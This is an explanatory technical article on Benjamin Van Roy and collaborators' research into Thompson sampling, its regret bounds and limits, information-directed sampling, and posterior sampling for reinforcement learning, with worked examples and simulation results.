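# Benjamin Van Roy's work on Thompson sampling and posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

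## Thompson sampling: choosing actions by sampling from beliefs

Thompson sampling is a method for making the same kind of decision many times while still learning which choice is best. The decision-maker, called an agent, is usually a computer program. It keeps a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. Before each decision, it draws one possibility at random from that distribution and takes the action that would be best if that possibility were true. It then observes the result, updates the distribution and repeats. The method dates from 1933. Since about 2013, Benjamin Van Roy and his collaborators have worked out much of the theory behind it and extended it to problems too large for the exact version.

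Van Roy has taught at Stanford since 1998 and founded the Efficient Agent Team, DeepMind's first research team in the United States, according to Stanford University's page *Benjamin Van Roy*. His main co-authors in this work are Daniel Russo, Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and Xiuyuan Lu. In 2018 he published *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, a 96-page introduction, with Russo (then at Columbia University), Osband (then at Google DeepMind), Wen (then at Adobe Research) and Abbas Kazerouni.

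### The bandit problem

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with different payout rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. In general there are A actions, each with an unknown average reward, and T rounds. In each round the agent takes one action and sees only that action's reward. A website choosing among banner ads has this problem. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not, and nobody finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different ad.

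An agent exploits when it takes the action that currently looks best, and explores when it tries an action to learn about it. Exploring usually lowers reward in the short run.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the actions' possible average rewards. After it collects data, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. Researchers measure the agent's performance by its regret, the reward it loses by having to learn. If θ* is the average reward of the best action and θ(t) is that of the action taken in round t, the regret over T rounds is the sum of θ* − θ(t). This sum depends on the actions' true average rewards. Bayesian regret is its expected value when those averages are drawn from the prior.

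### The algorithm and a worked example

Rewards of 0 and 1 keep the bookkeeping easy. The agent describes its belief about an action's success rate θ with a Beta distribution, a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible; this is the uniform prior. The mean is α/(α+β), and the curve narrows as α+β grows. A success multiplies the density by θ and a failure multiplies it by 1−θ, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution with one exponent raised by one. The agent only has to count:

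1. For each action, draw a number from that action's current Beta(α, β).
2. Take the action with the largest number.
3. After a success, add one to that action's α. After a failure, add one to its β. Leave the other actions alone.
4. Go back to step 1.

Russo and colleagues warn that the agent samples a plausible success rate for each action, not a plausible outcome. An agent that simulated outcomes would never settle on the better action. If two actions truly succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the worse one would succeed while the better one failed in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of simulated rounds, however much data the agent had.

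Their worked example has three actions and uniform priors. The agent has tried the first two actions a thousand times each and the third only three times. The table shows how likely three kinds of agent are to take each action next. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. An ε-greedy agent does the same, except that in a fraction ε of rounds (here 10%) it picks at random among all three.

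| Action | Successes | Belief | Greedy | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 of 1,000 | Beta(601,401) | 100% | 93.3% | 82% |
| 2 | 400 of 1,000 | Beta(401,601) | 0% | 3.3% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | Beta(2,3) | 0% | 3.3% | 18% |

Actions 2 and 3 have practically the same expected success rate, 0.4, but the agent knows much more about action 2. Its belief about action 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so a draw near 0.6 has practically no chance of occurring. For action 3 the standard deviation is 0.2. Draws for action 1 always fall close to 0.6, so the agent chooses action 3 roughly when that action's draw exceeds 0.6. For Beta(2,3), the probability of this equals the probability of at most one success in four trials with success probability 0.6, which is 0.4⁴ + 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.179.

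The 18% is also the probability, given the data, that action 3 is the best of the three. Thompson sampling draws from the posterior, so it chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. This is why the method is also called probability matching.

The greedy agent will probably never find out whether action 3 is better. The ε-greedy agent will, but half of its exploration goes to action 2, which has no realistic chance of being best. With fifty such actions instead of one, nearly all of its exploration would be wasted, and with a fixed ε the waste would never stop. Thompson sampling explores where there is still something useful to learn and automatically adjusts how often it does so. One more failure of action 3 cuts its share from 18% to about 9%, while a success raises it to about 32%. Three failures in a row bring it below 2%.

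The main alternative, optimism, also favors uncertain actions. An optimistic agent values each action at the highest level that is plausible given the data, its upper confidence bound (UCB), and takes the action with the highest bound. One common formula, UCB1, adds a bonus of √(1.5 ln t / n) to the estimated reward in round t, where n can stand for α+β. In the example, the bonus is about 0.11 for action 1 and 1.5 for action 3, so UCB1 is certain to take action 3 next. If action 3 kept succeeding 40% of the time, UCB1 would take it more than a hundred times in a row before returning to action 1. This bonus is larger than it needs to be, and an agent with tighter bounds would return sooner.

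### Eighty years of neglect

Thompson sampling predates the work of Van Roy's group. Thompson (1933) proposed it at Yale in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, for clinical trials with two treatments, where splitting patients evenly would give half of them the worse one. Academics then largely ignored the idea, partly because posteriors were hard to calculate for anything but simple models, although several researchers rediscovered it independently.

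Two sets of experiments revived Thompson sampling. In *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, Scott (2010), at Google, simulated ten website designs with success rates between 0 and 10%. Splitting visitors equally until a winner emerged produced more than ten times as much regret as Thompson sampling. Scott also compared Thompson sampling with the Gittins index, a calculation that is exactly optimal when future rewards count for less by a fixed factor each round. In that setting, Thompson sampling collected the least reward of the four methods tested, but its results varied least from run to run, and it had most often identified the best action by the end.

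A year later, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li of Yahoo! Research called the method "surprisingly unpopular" and compared it with optimistic methods. In one simulation, with a changing set of ten items over a million rounds, Thompson sampling's regret was 9,105, against 24,145 for a UCB algorithm. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 rounds, regret rose to 59,256 and 226,220, respectively. A UCB agent is deterministic, so it repeats the same choice between updates, while Thompson sampling varies its choices. The gap was smaller in a test with real advertisements and simulated clicks. Thompson sampling lost 3.81% of achievable clicks, compared with 4.14% for the best-tuned optimistic method, 5.00% for a greedy method, and 31.95% for random selection.

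Chapelle and Li suspected that Thompson sampling was unpopular because it had so little theory behind it. At the time, existing proofs showed only that it converges eventually and did not bound its regret. Starting in 2013, Russo and Van Roy proved regret bounds for it. By 2018, companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix had used the method.

### What the 2018 tutorial adds

Russo and colleagues first show how badly a greedy agent can do on an easy problem by comparing it with a Thompson sampling agent. The agents choose among three actions, which succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Both started from uniform priors, and each ran 10,000 times for 1,000 rounds. In the last round, the Thompson sampling agent took the best action in the vast majority of runs, and its regret per round shrank towards zero. The greedy agent's regret per round did not, because the agent often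 got stuck on a worse action.

We can calculate from the set-up how often the greedy agent gets stuck on a wrong action. An untried action has an estimated success rate of 0.5, so the agent leaves its first action only once failures outnumber successes. For an action that succeeds 70% of the time, the chance of this ever happening is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. A greedy agent that starts with the worst action therefore stays with it for good in 57% of runs, losing 0.2 successes per round. One that starts with the middle action stays with it in 75% of runs. Since each action is equally likely to come first, at least 44% of all greedy runs stay with a wrong action from the start. The comparison had the same outcome when Russo and colleagues drew new success rates from the prior for every run, so it does not depend on these three rates.

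Their second example is closer to the problems that interest Van Roy. A commuter wants the fastest route to work through a network of roads with unknown average travel times. The simulated network has 184,756 possible routes, and a bandit agent that treated each route as a separate action would need centuries of daily trips to try them all once. But the routes share just 220 road segments, and each trip reveals the travel time on 20 of them. The agent keeps a belief about each segment, so one trip changes what it believes about every other route that shares a segment with it. Every morning it draws a travel time for each segment from these beliefs and uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the best route for that draw. In the simulations, Thompson sampling's regret fell quickly towards zero, while ε-greedy agents learned far more slowly because the random routes they tried rarely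 provided useful information.

Scott had already measured how much shared structure helps. His test used 120 website designs, each a combination of four features, which could be things like font or colour. Thompson sampling lost an average of 745 successes over 10,000 trials when it kept a separate belief for each design, and 166 when it used a model of the features.

The agent's model has to capture the problem's structure, though. In a variant of the commuting problem, weather slows all roads at once and other events slow half of them. An agent that treated every delay as independent did substantially worse than one that modelled the correlations.

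Optimistic algorithms can also perform poorly when the problem has structure. In a simulation by Russo and colleagues, a recommender shows 100 of 1,000 items, and the user clicks the first appealing one, if any. After 20,000 rounds, the average regret was 71.5 for Thompson sampling, 135.4 for a greedy agent and 1,222.8 for UCB1. UCB1 scores a list as if all 100 items were simultaneously as attractive as the data allow, which is extremely unlikely. Reducing its optimism bonus to a twentieth lowered its regret to 115.3, but finding that setting required repeated simulations of the same problem. With 50 items and lists of ten, however, a tuned UCB agent did as well as Thompson sampling or better.

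Russo and colleagues also give practical advice, such as basing the prior on past experience where there is any. A uniform prior on an advertisement's click rate treats 90% as just as likely as 1%, which is unrealistic. If records of similar ads suggest Beta(1,100), the agent starts out almost certain that the rate is below 5%. In simulations with rates drawn from distributions like this one, an agent with a uniform prior learned more slowly and had higher regret. Thompson sampling can still perform well with a poor prior, however. Chapelle and Li used a uniform prior in a test where the best action succeeded 10% of the time and the others 8%, and Thompson sampling still beat their UCB algorithm.

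Sampling from the exact posterior is often impractical. If the commuter's navigation service sees only whether the driver liked the route, no simple counting rule gives the posterior, and the agent needs approximate draws. The Laplace approximation gets them by fitting a bell curve around the most probable parameter values. The bootstrap instead refits the model to a random resample of the past data. The plain bootstrap badly understates uncertainty in the early rounds, when there is little data to resample, so Russo and colleagues add a random draw from the prior to each refit. With either method, regret on the navigation problem fell toward zero over time. On problems where exact sampling is possible, the approximations came close to it. In their basic form, both methods process the entire history before every decision, so each round takes more computation than the last. Other versions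 reduce the computation by updating a fixed-size summary, and Van Roy's group developed one of them, ensemble sampling, into a separate line of research.

Ordinary Thompson sampling explores less and less as its beliefs narrow, which is a mistake if the best action can change over time. The agent can instead drop observations older than some cutoff, or gradually discount old evidence. To discount, it multiplies every α and β by 1−γ in each round and adds γ times the prior value, before counting the new result. With γ = 0.01 and a uniform prior, α+β never rises above 102, so the agent is never more certain than about a hundred observations would make it, and it never quite stops exploring. In simulations where success rates drifted at this pace, the discounting version kept performing reasonably while the ordinary one got worse. No algorithm's regret goes to zero in such an environment, because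 there is always something new to learn.

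## Why Thompson sampling learns quickly, and where it fails

In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved their first regret bounds for Thompson sampling by reusing other researchers' proofs for optimistic algorithms. Many such proofs already existed, and they carry over to Thompson sampling almost unchanged.

### The argument in a few lines

Let f(a) be the true average reward of action a, a* the action that maximizes f, and a_t the action the agent takes in round t. The agent is uncertain about a*, and Thompson sampling picks each action with the posterior probability that it is a*, so a* and a_t have the same distribution given the history of past actions and rewards.

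Now take any function U_t that assigns a number to each action and depends only on the history. Since a* and a_t have the same distribution, U_t(a*) and U_t(a_t) have the same expected value. We can add U_t(a_t) − U_t(a*) to the regret of round t without changing its expectation, and rearrange:

E[f(a*) − f(a_t)] = E[U_t(a_t) − f(a_t)] + E[f(a*) − U_t(a*)]

Summing the identity over the rounds gives the Bayesian regret. The identity holds for any U_t, but it is useful when U_t is an upper confidence bound. Then U_t(a*) almost always lies above f(a*), so the last term is negative or tiny. The other term is the gap between U_t and f at the action the agent took, which shrinks as the agent gathers data on that action.

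An optimistic agent takes the action with the highest U_t, so U_t(a_t) is at least U_t(a*), and the same line holds with "≤" in place of "=". A regret proof for an optimistic algorithm has to show that U_t rarely falls below the true value, and that the gaps between the two add up slowly whatever actions the agent takes. Both facts also apply to Thompson sampling.

An optimistic agent has to compute U_t, and it explores too much if U_t is loose. Thompson sampling never computes U_t, which appears only in the proof. Since the identity holds for every U_t, the proof can use the tightest one that anyone can devise, even after the agent has run.

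### The bounds

With A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, a suitable U_t is the average reward so far plus a bonus proportional to √(log T / n), where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action. Over N uses of one action, the terms 1/√n add up to at most 2√N. The total over all actions is largest when the agent divides its T rounds evenly, which gives 2√(AT). The Bayesian regret is therefore at most of order √(AT log T) for any prior, even if the actions' rewards depend on each other.

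The constants in the bound are loose. With ten actions, the explicit formula guarantees almost nothing after 10,000 rounds. After a million, it guarantees an average loss below 0.12 per round. Bubeck and Liu soon removed the logarithm by using a sharper confidence bound in the same identity, which gave a bound of 14√(AT) on the expected total loss for A actions and T rounds. They also showed that for some priors no algorithm can keep this loss below √(AT)/20.

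When each action has d known features and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, the bound is of order d√T ln T. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, which may even be infinite. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of ln T.

Thompson sampling can also be much easier to compute in such problems. If the possible actions are all the points that satisfy a set of linear constraints, the agent only has to solve a linear program each round, which is routine. Maximizing a standard upper confidence bound over the same points is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

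*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) builds on the identity to study agents that should sample from a distribution favoring good actions instead of always taking the best one, as in some fine-tuning of language models. Their loss depends on the squares of the confidence gaps. If the gaps shrink like 1/√n, their squares shrink like 1/n and add up to about log T instead of √T. This logarithmic rate holds for a fixed degree of randomness in the target distribution, and the advantage disappears as the target approaches always taking the best action.

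### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy also wanted a bound for reward functions of any shape. The difficulty of such a problem depends on how much the agent can infer about one action from trying others. They invented the eluder dimension to measure this.

Suppose the agent knows that the reward function belongs to some class. An action is dependent on earlier actions, at precision ε, if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the earlier actions sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε on this one. The eluder dimension at precision ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of those before it, at some common precision of ε or coarser. The name comes from an imagined opponent who keeps trying to show the agent actions whose rewards it cannot yet predict.

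Suppose rewards are linear in two features. Once the agent knows the rewards of the actions (1,0) and (0,1), it can calculate the reward of (3,2) or any other action, so the opponent cannot surprise it after two steps. With d features and an error tolerance of ε, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). If instead exactly one of a thousand boxes contains a prize, opening an empty box reveals almost nothing about the others, and the eluder dimension is about a thousand.

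The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure of complexity for prediction problems, is only 1 for the boxes. Predicting what a box contains is easy, since "empty" is right for 999 of the thousand. Russo and Van Roy needed a new measure because this one doesn't capture how hard it is to find the prize.

Their general bound is of order √(E × K × T log T), where E is the eluder dimension at precision 1/T and K measures how many distinguishable functions the class contains. For linear rewards it reproduces d√T log T. It also gave the first guarantee for Thompson sampling in generalized linear models, where the reward, such as a click probability, is an increasing function of a weighted sum. To get a guarantee for a new kind of model, a researcher only has to bound E and K, and the agent can run without knowing either.

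### Simulations against optimistic algorithms

Russo and Van Roy compared Thompson sampling with two UCB algorithms on linear problems with ten features, 100 actions and 1,000 rounds, averaging the results over 5,000 trials. They drew the unknown weights from a normal distribution and added normal noise to the rewards. Thompson sampling had an average regret of 97.5, compared with 198.7 for the UCB algorithm by Srinivas and colleagues and 339.7 for the one by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. Russo and Van Roy had tuned the parameters of both UCB algorithms to minimize regret, and they gave the Abbasi-Yadkori algorithm the true length of the weight vector.

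A fourth agent, also optimistic, had the lowest regret, 68.9. Its bonus was a multiple of the posterior standard deviation, and Russo and Van Roy tuned the multiple by trial and error for these 1,000 rounds. So the problem in this test was that the published confidence bounds were too wide, not optimism itself. Thompson sampling did well without anyone having to design or tune a bound.

### The objection: averages over a prior

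All these bounds concern Bayesian regret, which is averaged over worlds drawn from the agent's prior. Most of the bandit literature instead bounds worst-case regret, which is the regret in the hardest world of a class. An agent with low Bayesian regret can still do terribly in some worlds, and the Bayesian bounds assume that the agent's prior correctly describes how worlds arise.

Russo and Van Roy replied that existing worst-case proofs for Thompson sampling fixed one convenient, uninformative prior, while the method's main strength is that it can use real prior knowledge. They also pointed out that regret cannot often be far above its average. By Markov's inequality, the probability under the prior that it exceeds ten times its average is at most 10%. In some symmetric problems, regret is the same in every world, so the average equals the worst case.

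They also bounded the regret when the prior is wrong. Suppose the world is drawn from a distribution μ, but the agent uses the prior ν. Its expected regret is then at most the Bayesian regret under ν, multiplied by the largest ratio of any world's probability under μ to its probability under ν. If ν gives every world at least half its probability under μ, the bound is at most twice the Bayesian regret under ν.

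This protects an agent whose prior is roughly right but does little for one whose prior nearly rules out the truth. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contains an example with safe actions that pay 1/2 on average and risky ones that may pay 3/4. The agent acts for T rounds, and its prior gives a risky action only about a 1/T² chance of being good. The probability that it ever tries one is of order 1/T. If good risky actions are actually common, the agent loses 1/4 in nearly every round. The multiplier in Russo and Van Roy's bound is then of order T², which makes the bound useless.

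The correct model may also be missing from those the agent considers. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the outcomes when there are two actions. Regret can vanish or persist forever, depending on whether the agent's updates push it towards the action that actually yields more reward.

The worst-case objection does not hold for independent actions, because Agrawal and Goyal proved in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) that worst-case regret is also of order √(AT ln T). The objection is serious for linear rewards. In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020), Hamidi and Bayati constructed problems in which regret grows linearly with time for a number of rounds exponential in d. The known remedy was to widen the posterior by a factor of about √d before sampling, which gives a worst-case bound of order d√(dT). This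 bound is a factor of √d worse than that of the best optimistic algorithms, and Hamidi and Bayati showed that it cannot be improved in general.

The posterior was widened to force optimism. Earlier worst-case proofs relied on rounds in which the sampled model predicted at least as much reward as the true one, and these rounds become rare as the dimension d grows. According to *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026), widening the posterior amounts to giving each observation about 1/d of its normal weight.

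Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, showed that Thompson sampling often does not need this help. They proved a worst-case regret bound of order d√T log T for the unmodified algorithm when the set of actions is smoothly rounded, like a ball. On such a set, a small change in the sampled weights always changes the action slightly, so the agent keeps learning in every direction, and a slightly different action loses little reward. Rounds in which the sampled model is pessimistic also reduce uncertainty, an effect left out of older proofs. Optimism is therefore convenient for analyzing Thompson sampling but does not always explain why it works.

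The counterexamples have a different geometry, with an action that yields little reward and no information, so an agent that comes to favor it cannot discover its mistake. Deliberate optimism does help here. "Feel-good" Thompson sampling shifts the posterior towards models that predict high rewards. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) gives it a regret bound of about d√T that holds with high probability in any fixed environment, as long as the prior puts enough weight near the truth.

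### Regret as the price of information

In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) gave a proof that shows how a good prior reduces regret, which the proof through confidence bounds does not. They measure the agent's uncertainty about which action is best by the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, where p runs over each action's probability of being best. Entropy is zero when the agent is sure and ln A when all A actions are equally likely. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in this entropy.

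The information ratio Γ is the square of a round's expected regret divided by the information gained in that round. If Γ is small, the agent can incur high regret only when it learns a lot. Each round's expected regret is √(Γ × information gained), and the total information gained over T rounds cannot exceed the initial entropy H. The sum of these T square roots is largest when every round gains H/T, so the total regret is at most T × √(ΓH/T) = √(ΓHT).

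Russo and Van Roy proved that Γ for Thompson sampling is at most A/2 in any bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1, at most d/2 with linear rewards, and at most 1/2 if the agent sees the reward every action would have given. Prior knowledge reduces the regret bound by lowering H. With 1,000 equally likely actions, H is 6.9. If the agent is already 99% sure of one action and spreads the rest evenly, H is about 0.125, and the regret bound is more than seven times smaller.

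The entropy can be infinite when there are infinitely many actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) addresses this by showing that the agent only needs to learn an approximation of the truth, since nearly identical actions earn nearly identical rewards.

### When the useful action is a bad one

Thompson sampling only takes actions that might be best. This is usually sensible, but it can lose a lot of reward even when the prior is correct. In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), Russo and Van Roy give an example with actions numbered from 0 to K. Action θ gives a reward of 1, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to K. Action 0 gives a reward of 1/(2θ), and the other actions give nothing. Thompson sampling never takes action 0 because its reward is at most 1/2, even though taking it once would reveal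 θ.

Thompson sampling and UCB agents never take action 0. They try the ordinary actions one by one, and with K = 1,000 they fail about 500 times on average before finding the good one. An agent that took action 0 once would lose less than 1 unit of reward in total. Even a greedy agent would start with action 0, because that action has an expected reward of about 0.004, compared with 0.001 for any other action.

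Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses action probabilities that minimize the information ratio in each round. In the example, the first-round ratio is about 126 for Thompson sampling and 0.14 for action 0, so the agent takes action 0 and then knows the answer. By construction, the ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's, so the earlier bounds on Γ also apply to this method.

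Russo and Van Roy admit that the revealing action is contrived, but they found the same weakness in a more natural problem. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 features matters, and an action can spread its weight over any set of features. Thompson sampling tests one feature at a time and may need about a thousand rounds to find the right one. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining candidates at once and finds it in ten. Testing more features at once doesn't lower the expected reward, because the test is more likely to succeed but gives a proportionally smaller reward when it does.

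Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. For example, a shop that can display all its products at once always does best by displaying them all. An agent that sought information about everything might hide a customer's favorite product to learn the second favorite, but information-directed sampling has no reason to, because doing so reveals nothing about which action is best.

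Information-directed sampling is harder to compute than Thompson sampling, which needs only one draw from the posterior. It requires the expected regret and information gain of every action, and calculating these can involve difficult integrals. It also optimizes only one round ahead. Still, in Russo and Van Roy's simulations it outperformed both Thompson sampling and UCB algorithms, even on standard bandit problems, where those methods were already known to work well.

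Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, also measured how much Thompson sampling could be improved. For problems with two actions, they calculated a policy that plans ahead by minimizing the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds. In simulations where the agent already knew the value of one action, this policy had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. An agent that planned just one decision, assuming it would use Thompson sampling from then on, closed much of the gap.

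Even with a correct prior, Thompson sampling's regret can grow quickly as problems get larger. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (2026) considers agents that search for the lowest point of an unknown bowl-shaped function. Earlier work had shown that Thompson sampling can fail catastrophically on such functions in high dimensions. The paper shows that regret grows only polynomially with the dimension if the function varies along a single unknown direction.

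## Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the current reward and the situation the agent faces next, whereas in a bandit problem it affects only the current round's reward. A reinforcement learning agent may therefore have to act for many steps before it learns anything useful. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013) extended the theory of Thompson sampling to this setting.

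### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a random reward with average r(s,a), between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Both depend only on the current state and action. The episode ends after H steps and the agent starts again, so K episodes take T = HK steps.

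A policy specifies an action for every state and step, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode. An agent that knows the MDP can compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step. At each step it picks the action with the highest r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′), where V(s′) is the value it has already computed for s′ at the next step. The regret of an episode is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the agent followed.

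### The algorithm

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) starts from a prior over MDPs and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one MDP from the current posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that MDP.
3. Follow this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with the rewards and transitions observed.

Malcolm Strens proposed the algorithm in 2000 under the name "Bayesian Dynamic Programming", as a heuristic without performance guarantees. Osband and colleagues later proved guarantees for it.

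With a small number of states, the agent can again update its posterior by counting. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For each state and action, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state and adds one whenever it observes that transition. Planning takes no more computation than solving one known MDP, whereas many optimistic algorithms have to search a set of plausible MDPs for the one with the highest value.

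### Deep exploration

The agent keeps the same sampled MDP for a whole episode because some discoveries take many coordinated steps. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) illustrates this with a chain of N states. The agent starts at the left end and has N steps. Going right every time earns a reward, and any other policy has an expected reward of zero. An agent that picks directions at random succeeds in about one episode in 2^N, which is about one in a million for 20 states and one in 10^30 for 100.

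A PSRL agent that has never seen the right end considers a large reward there possible. Eventually it draws an MDP with such a reward, and the optimal policy for that MDP goes right at every step. The agent follows that policy to the end and learns whether the reward exists. If it drew a new MDP at every step, a later draw might favor going left, and the agent would turn around before reaching the end. Exploration that follows a plan over many steps is called deep exploration. In Osband and Van Roy's simulations of chains with up to 100 states, PSRL learned the optimal policy in all ten runs at every length.

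An agent can perform deep exploration without a model of the environment. It draws a random value function, which estimates the future reward that follows each action in each state, and takes the actions with the highest estimates for the whole episode. One such method, randomized least-squares value iteration, adds random noise to the recorded rewards and refits the value estimates to all past data, as Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) explain in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*. The noise averages out where the agent has a lot of data, so the estimates vary mainly where it has little. Bootstrapped DQN, covered in the next section, applies the same idea to neural networks.

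### Why the regret stays small

The proof for PSRL rests on the same fact as the bandit proof. Let M* be the true MDP and π* its optimal policy, and let M be the MDP the agent draws and π the optimal policy for M. Given the history, M* and M have the same distribution, so their optimal values have the same expectation. Writing V(M, π) for the value of policy π in M, the expected regret of an episode is therefore

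E[V(M*, π*) − V(M*, π)] = E[V(M, π) − V(M*, π)]

The unknown policy π* no longer appears, and the remaining term is the difference between the reward π would receive if the sampled MDP were the true one and the reward it actually receives.

Osband and colleagues split this difference into one error per step. The error at each step is the error in the sampled reward plus the error in the sampled transition probabilities weighted by the value of the next states. Only the states the agent visits contribute, so whenever the sampled MDP is badly wrong in a way that reduces reward, the agent also collects data that corrects it.

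After n visits to a state and action, the sampled and true transition probabilities differ by a total of order √(S/n), ignoring logarithms. The value of a next state is at most H, so the error at that step is at most of order H√(S/n). The sum of 1/√n over all visits to the SA state-action pairs is at most of order √(SAT). Multiplying by H√S gives a Bayesian regret bound of order HS√(AT) for any prior, up to logarithmic factors.

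### Tests against an optimistic algorithm

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar regret bound. They tested both on RiverSwim, a chain of six states, and on random MDPs with ten states and five actions. In RiverSwim, swimming left, with the current, always works and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the right end has a much larger reward. The table shows total regret over 10,000 steps, based on 20 simulations.

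| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

In the runs without resets, the agent drew a new MDP whenever its visit count for any state-action pair had doubled, a rule taken from UCRL2.

PSRL had an advantage on the random MDPs because they came from its own prior. Its lead was even larger on RiverSwim, which did not come from that prior, with 18 to 34 times less regret. The theory doesn't explain this lead, because HS√(AT) is about 17,000 for episodic RiverSwim, more than all the reward available in 10,000 steps.

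### Where optimism loses data

Osband and Van Roy traced UCRL2's poor results to the way it builds its confidence sets. Like UCB1 in the recommender example, UCRL2 assumes the best plausible case for every state and action at once. Suppose an episode leads to one of S states at random, and each state has a fixed reward of 0 or 1. The average reward over past episodes is a good estimate of the value. UCRL2 adds a bonus to every state, and because the bonuses do not cancel, its optimistic estimate is too wide by a factor of about √S. Adding up separate bonuses over the H steps of an episode wastes data in the same way. PSRL's sampled rewards are too high in some states and too low in others, so most of the error averages out.

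An optimistic algorithm could use tighter confidence sets that account for all states and steps jointly, but Osband and Van Roy argue that computing with them would probably be intractable. Posterior sampling gets the benefit of such sets without computing them, as it does in bandits. Osband and Van Roy proved that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the regret bound for any optimistic algorithm analyzed in the standard way.

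They also improved PSRL's bound to H√(SAT), which is lower than the 2013 bound by a factor of √S. The proof requires a prior in which the transition probabilities of each state and action are independent and follow a Dirichlet distribution. They conjectured that under such priors the true rate is √(HSAT), lower by another factor of √H, and that no algorithm can do better.

Their evidence for the conjecture came from the chain. If S and H both equal N, the 2013 bound implies a learning time that grows like N⁵, the 2017 bound N⁴, and the conjecture N³. The measured learning time grew at close to N⁵ for UCRL2 and close to N³ for PSRL. Doubling the length of the chain therefore multiplies learning time by about 32 with UCRL2 and about 8 with PSRL.

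### The minimax question, settled in 2026

Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that unmodified PSRL attains the minimax rate for any prior, including priors under which an observation in one state changes the agent's beliefs about other states.

The minimax rate depends on whether the dynamics can change from step to step. If they can, the agent has to learn separate transition probabilities for each of the H steps, and the rate is √(SAH³K). Goo and Hong's main theorem matches it up to logarithmic factors. Since T = HK, this rate equals the 2017 bound H√(SAT), but that bound was for the easier problem in which the dynamics are the same at every step. For that problem the minimax rate is H√(SAK), which equals the conjectured √(HSAT). Goo and Hong also prove this rate in an appendix, so no √H gap remains.

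The main difficulty was that the sampled transition probabilities and the sampled values depend on each other. The transition error at each step is (P − P*)V, where P and V are the transition probabilities and next-step values in the sampled MDP, and P* gives the true transition probabilities. If V were fixed in advance, this would be the error of a simple average and would not grow with the number of states S. But V is computed from the sampled MDP, so earlier proofs for general priors had to allow for every possible V, which added a factor of √S to their bounds.

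Goo and Hong insert the observed transition frequencies, F, between the two models:

(P − F)V + (F − P*)V* + (F − P*)(V − V*)

In (F − P*)V*, the values and the probabilities come from the same MDP, so fixing the MDP fixes the values, and the simple bound applies. The simple bound also applies to (P − F)V, because the sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true one. Only (F − P*)(V − V*) requires the bound with the extra √S. This term contains the difference between sampled and true values, which shrinks as the agent learns. Goo and Hong bound the variance of this difference by the model errors and the regret itself, so the extra √S appears only in a term that grows much more slowly with K.

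The factor of √H disappears because the variances of the next state's value add up to only about H² over an episode. The error at a step is of order √(v/n), where v is this variance and n is the visit count. Treating the steps separately allows each v to be as large as H², for a total of H³ per episode. The total is smaller because an agent that has just reached a bad state has little more value to lose. Combined with the visit counts, the smaller total gives √(H²K × SAH) when the dynamics vary by step and √(H²K × SA) when they do not, which are the two minimax rates.

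The slow-growing term can still matter in practice. When the dynamics vary by step, it is of order S²AH², and the main term exceeds it only after about S³AH episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states, five actions and 20 steps per episode, that is 100,000 episodes.

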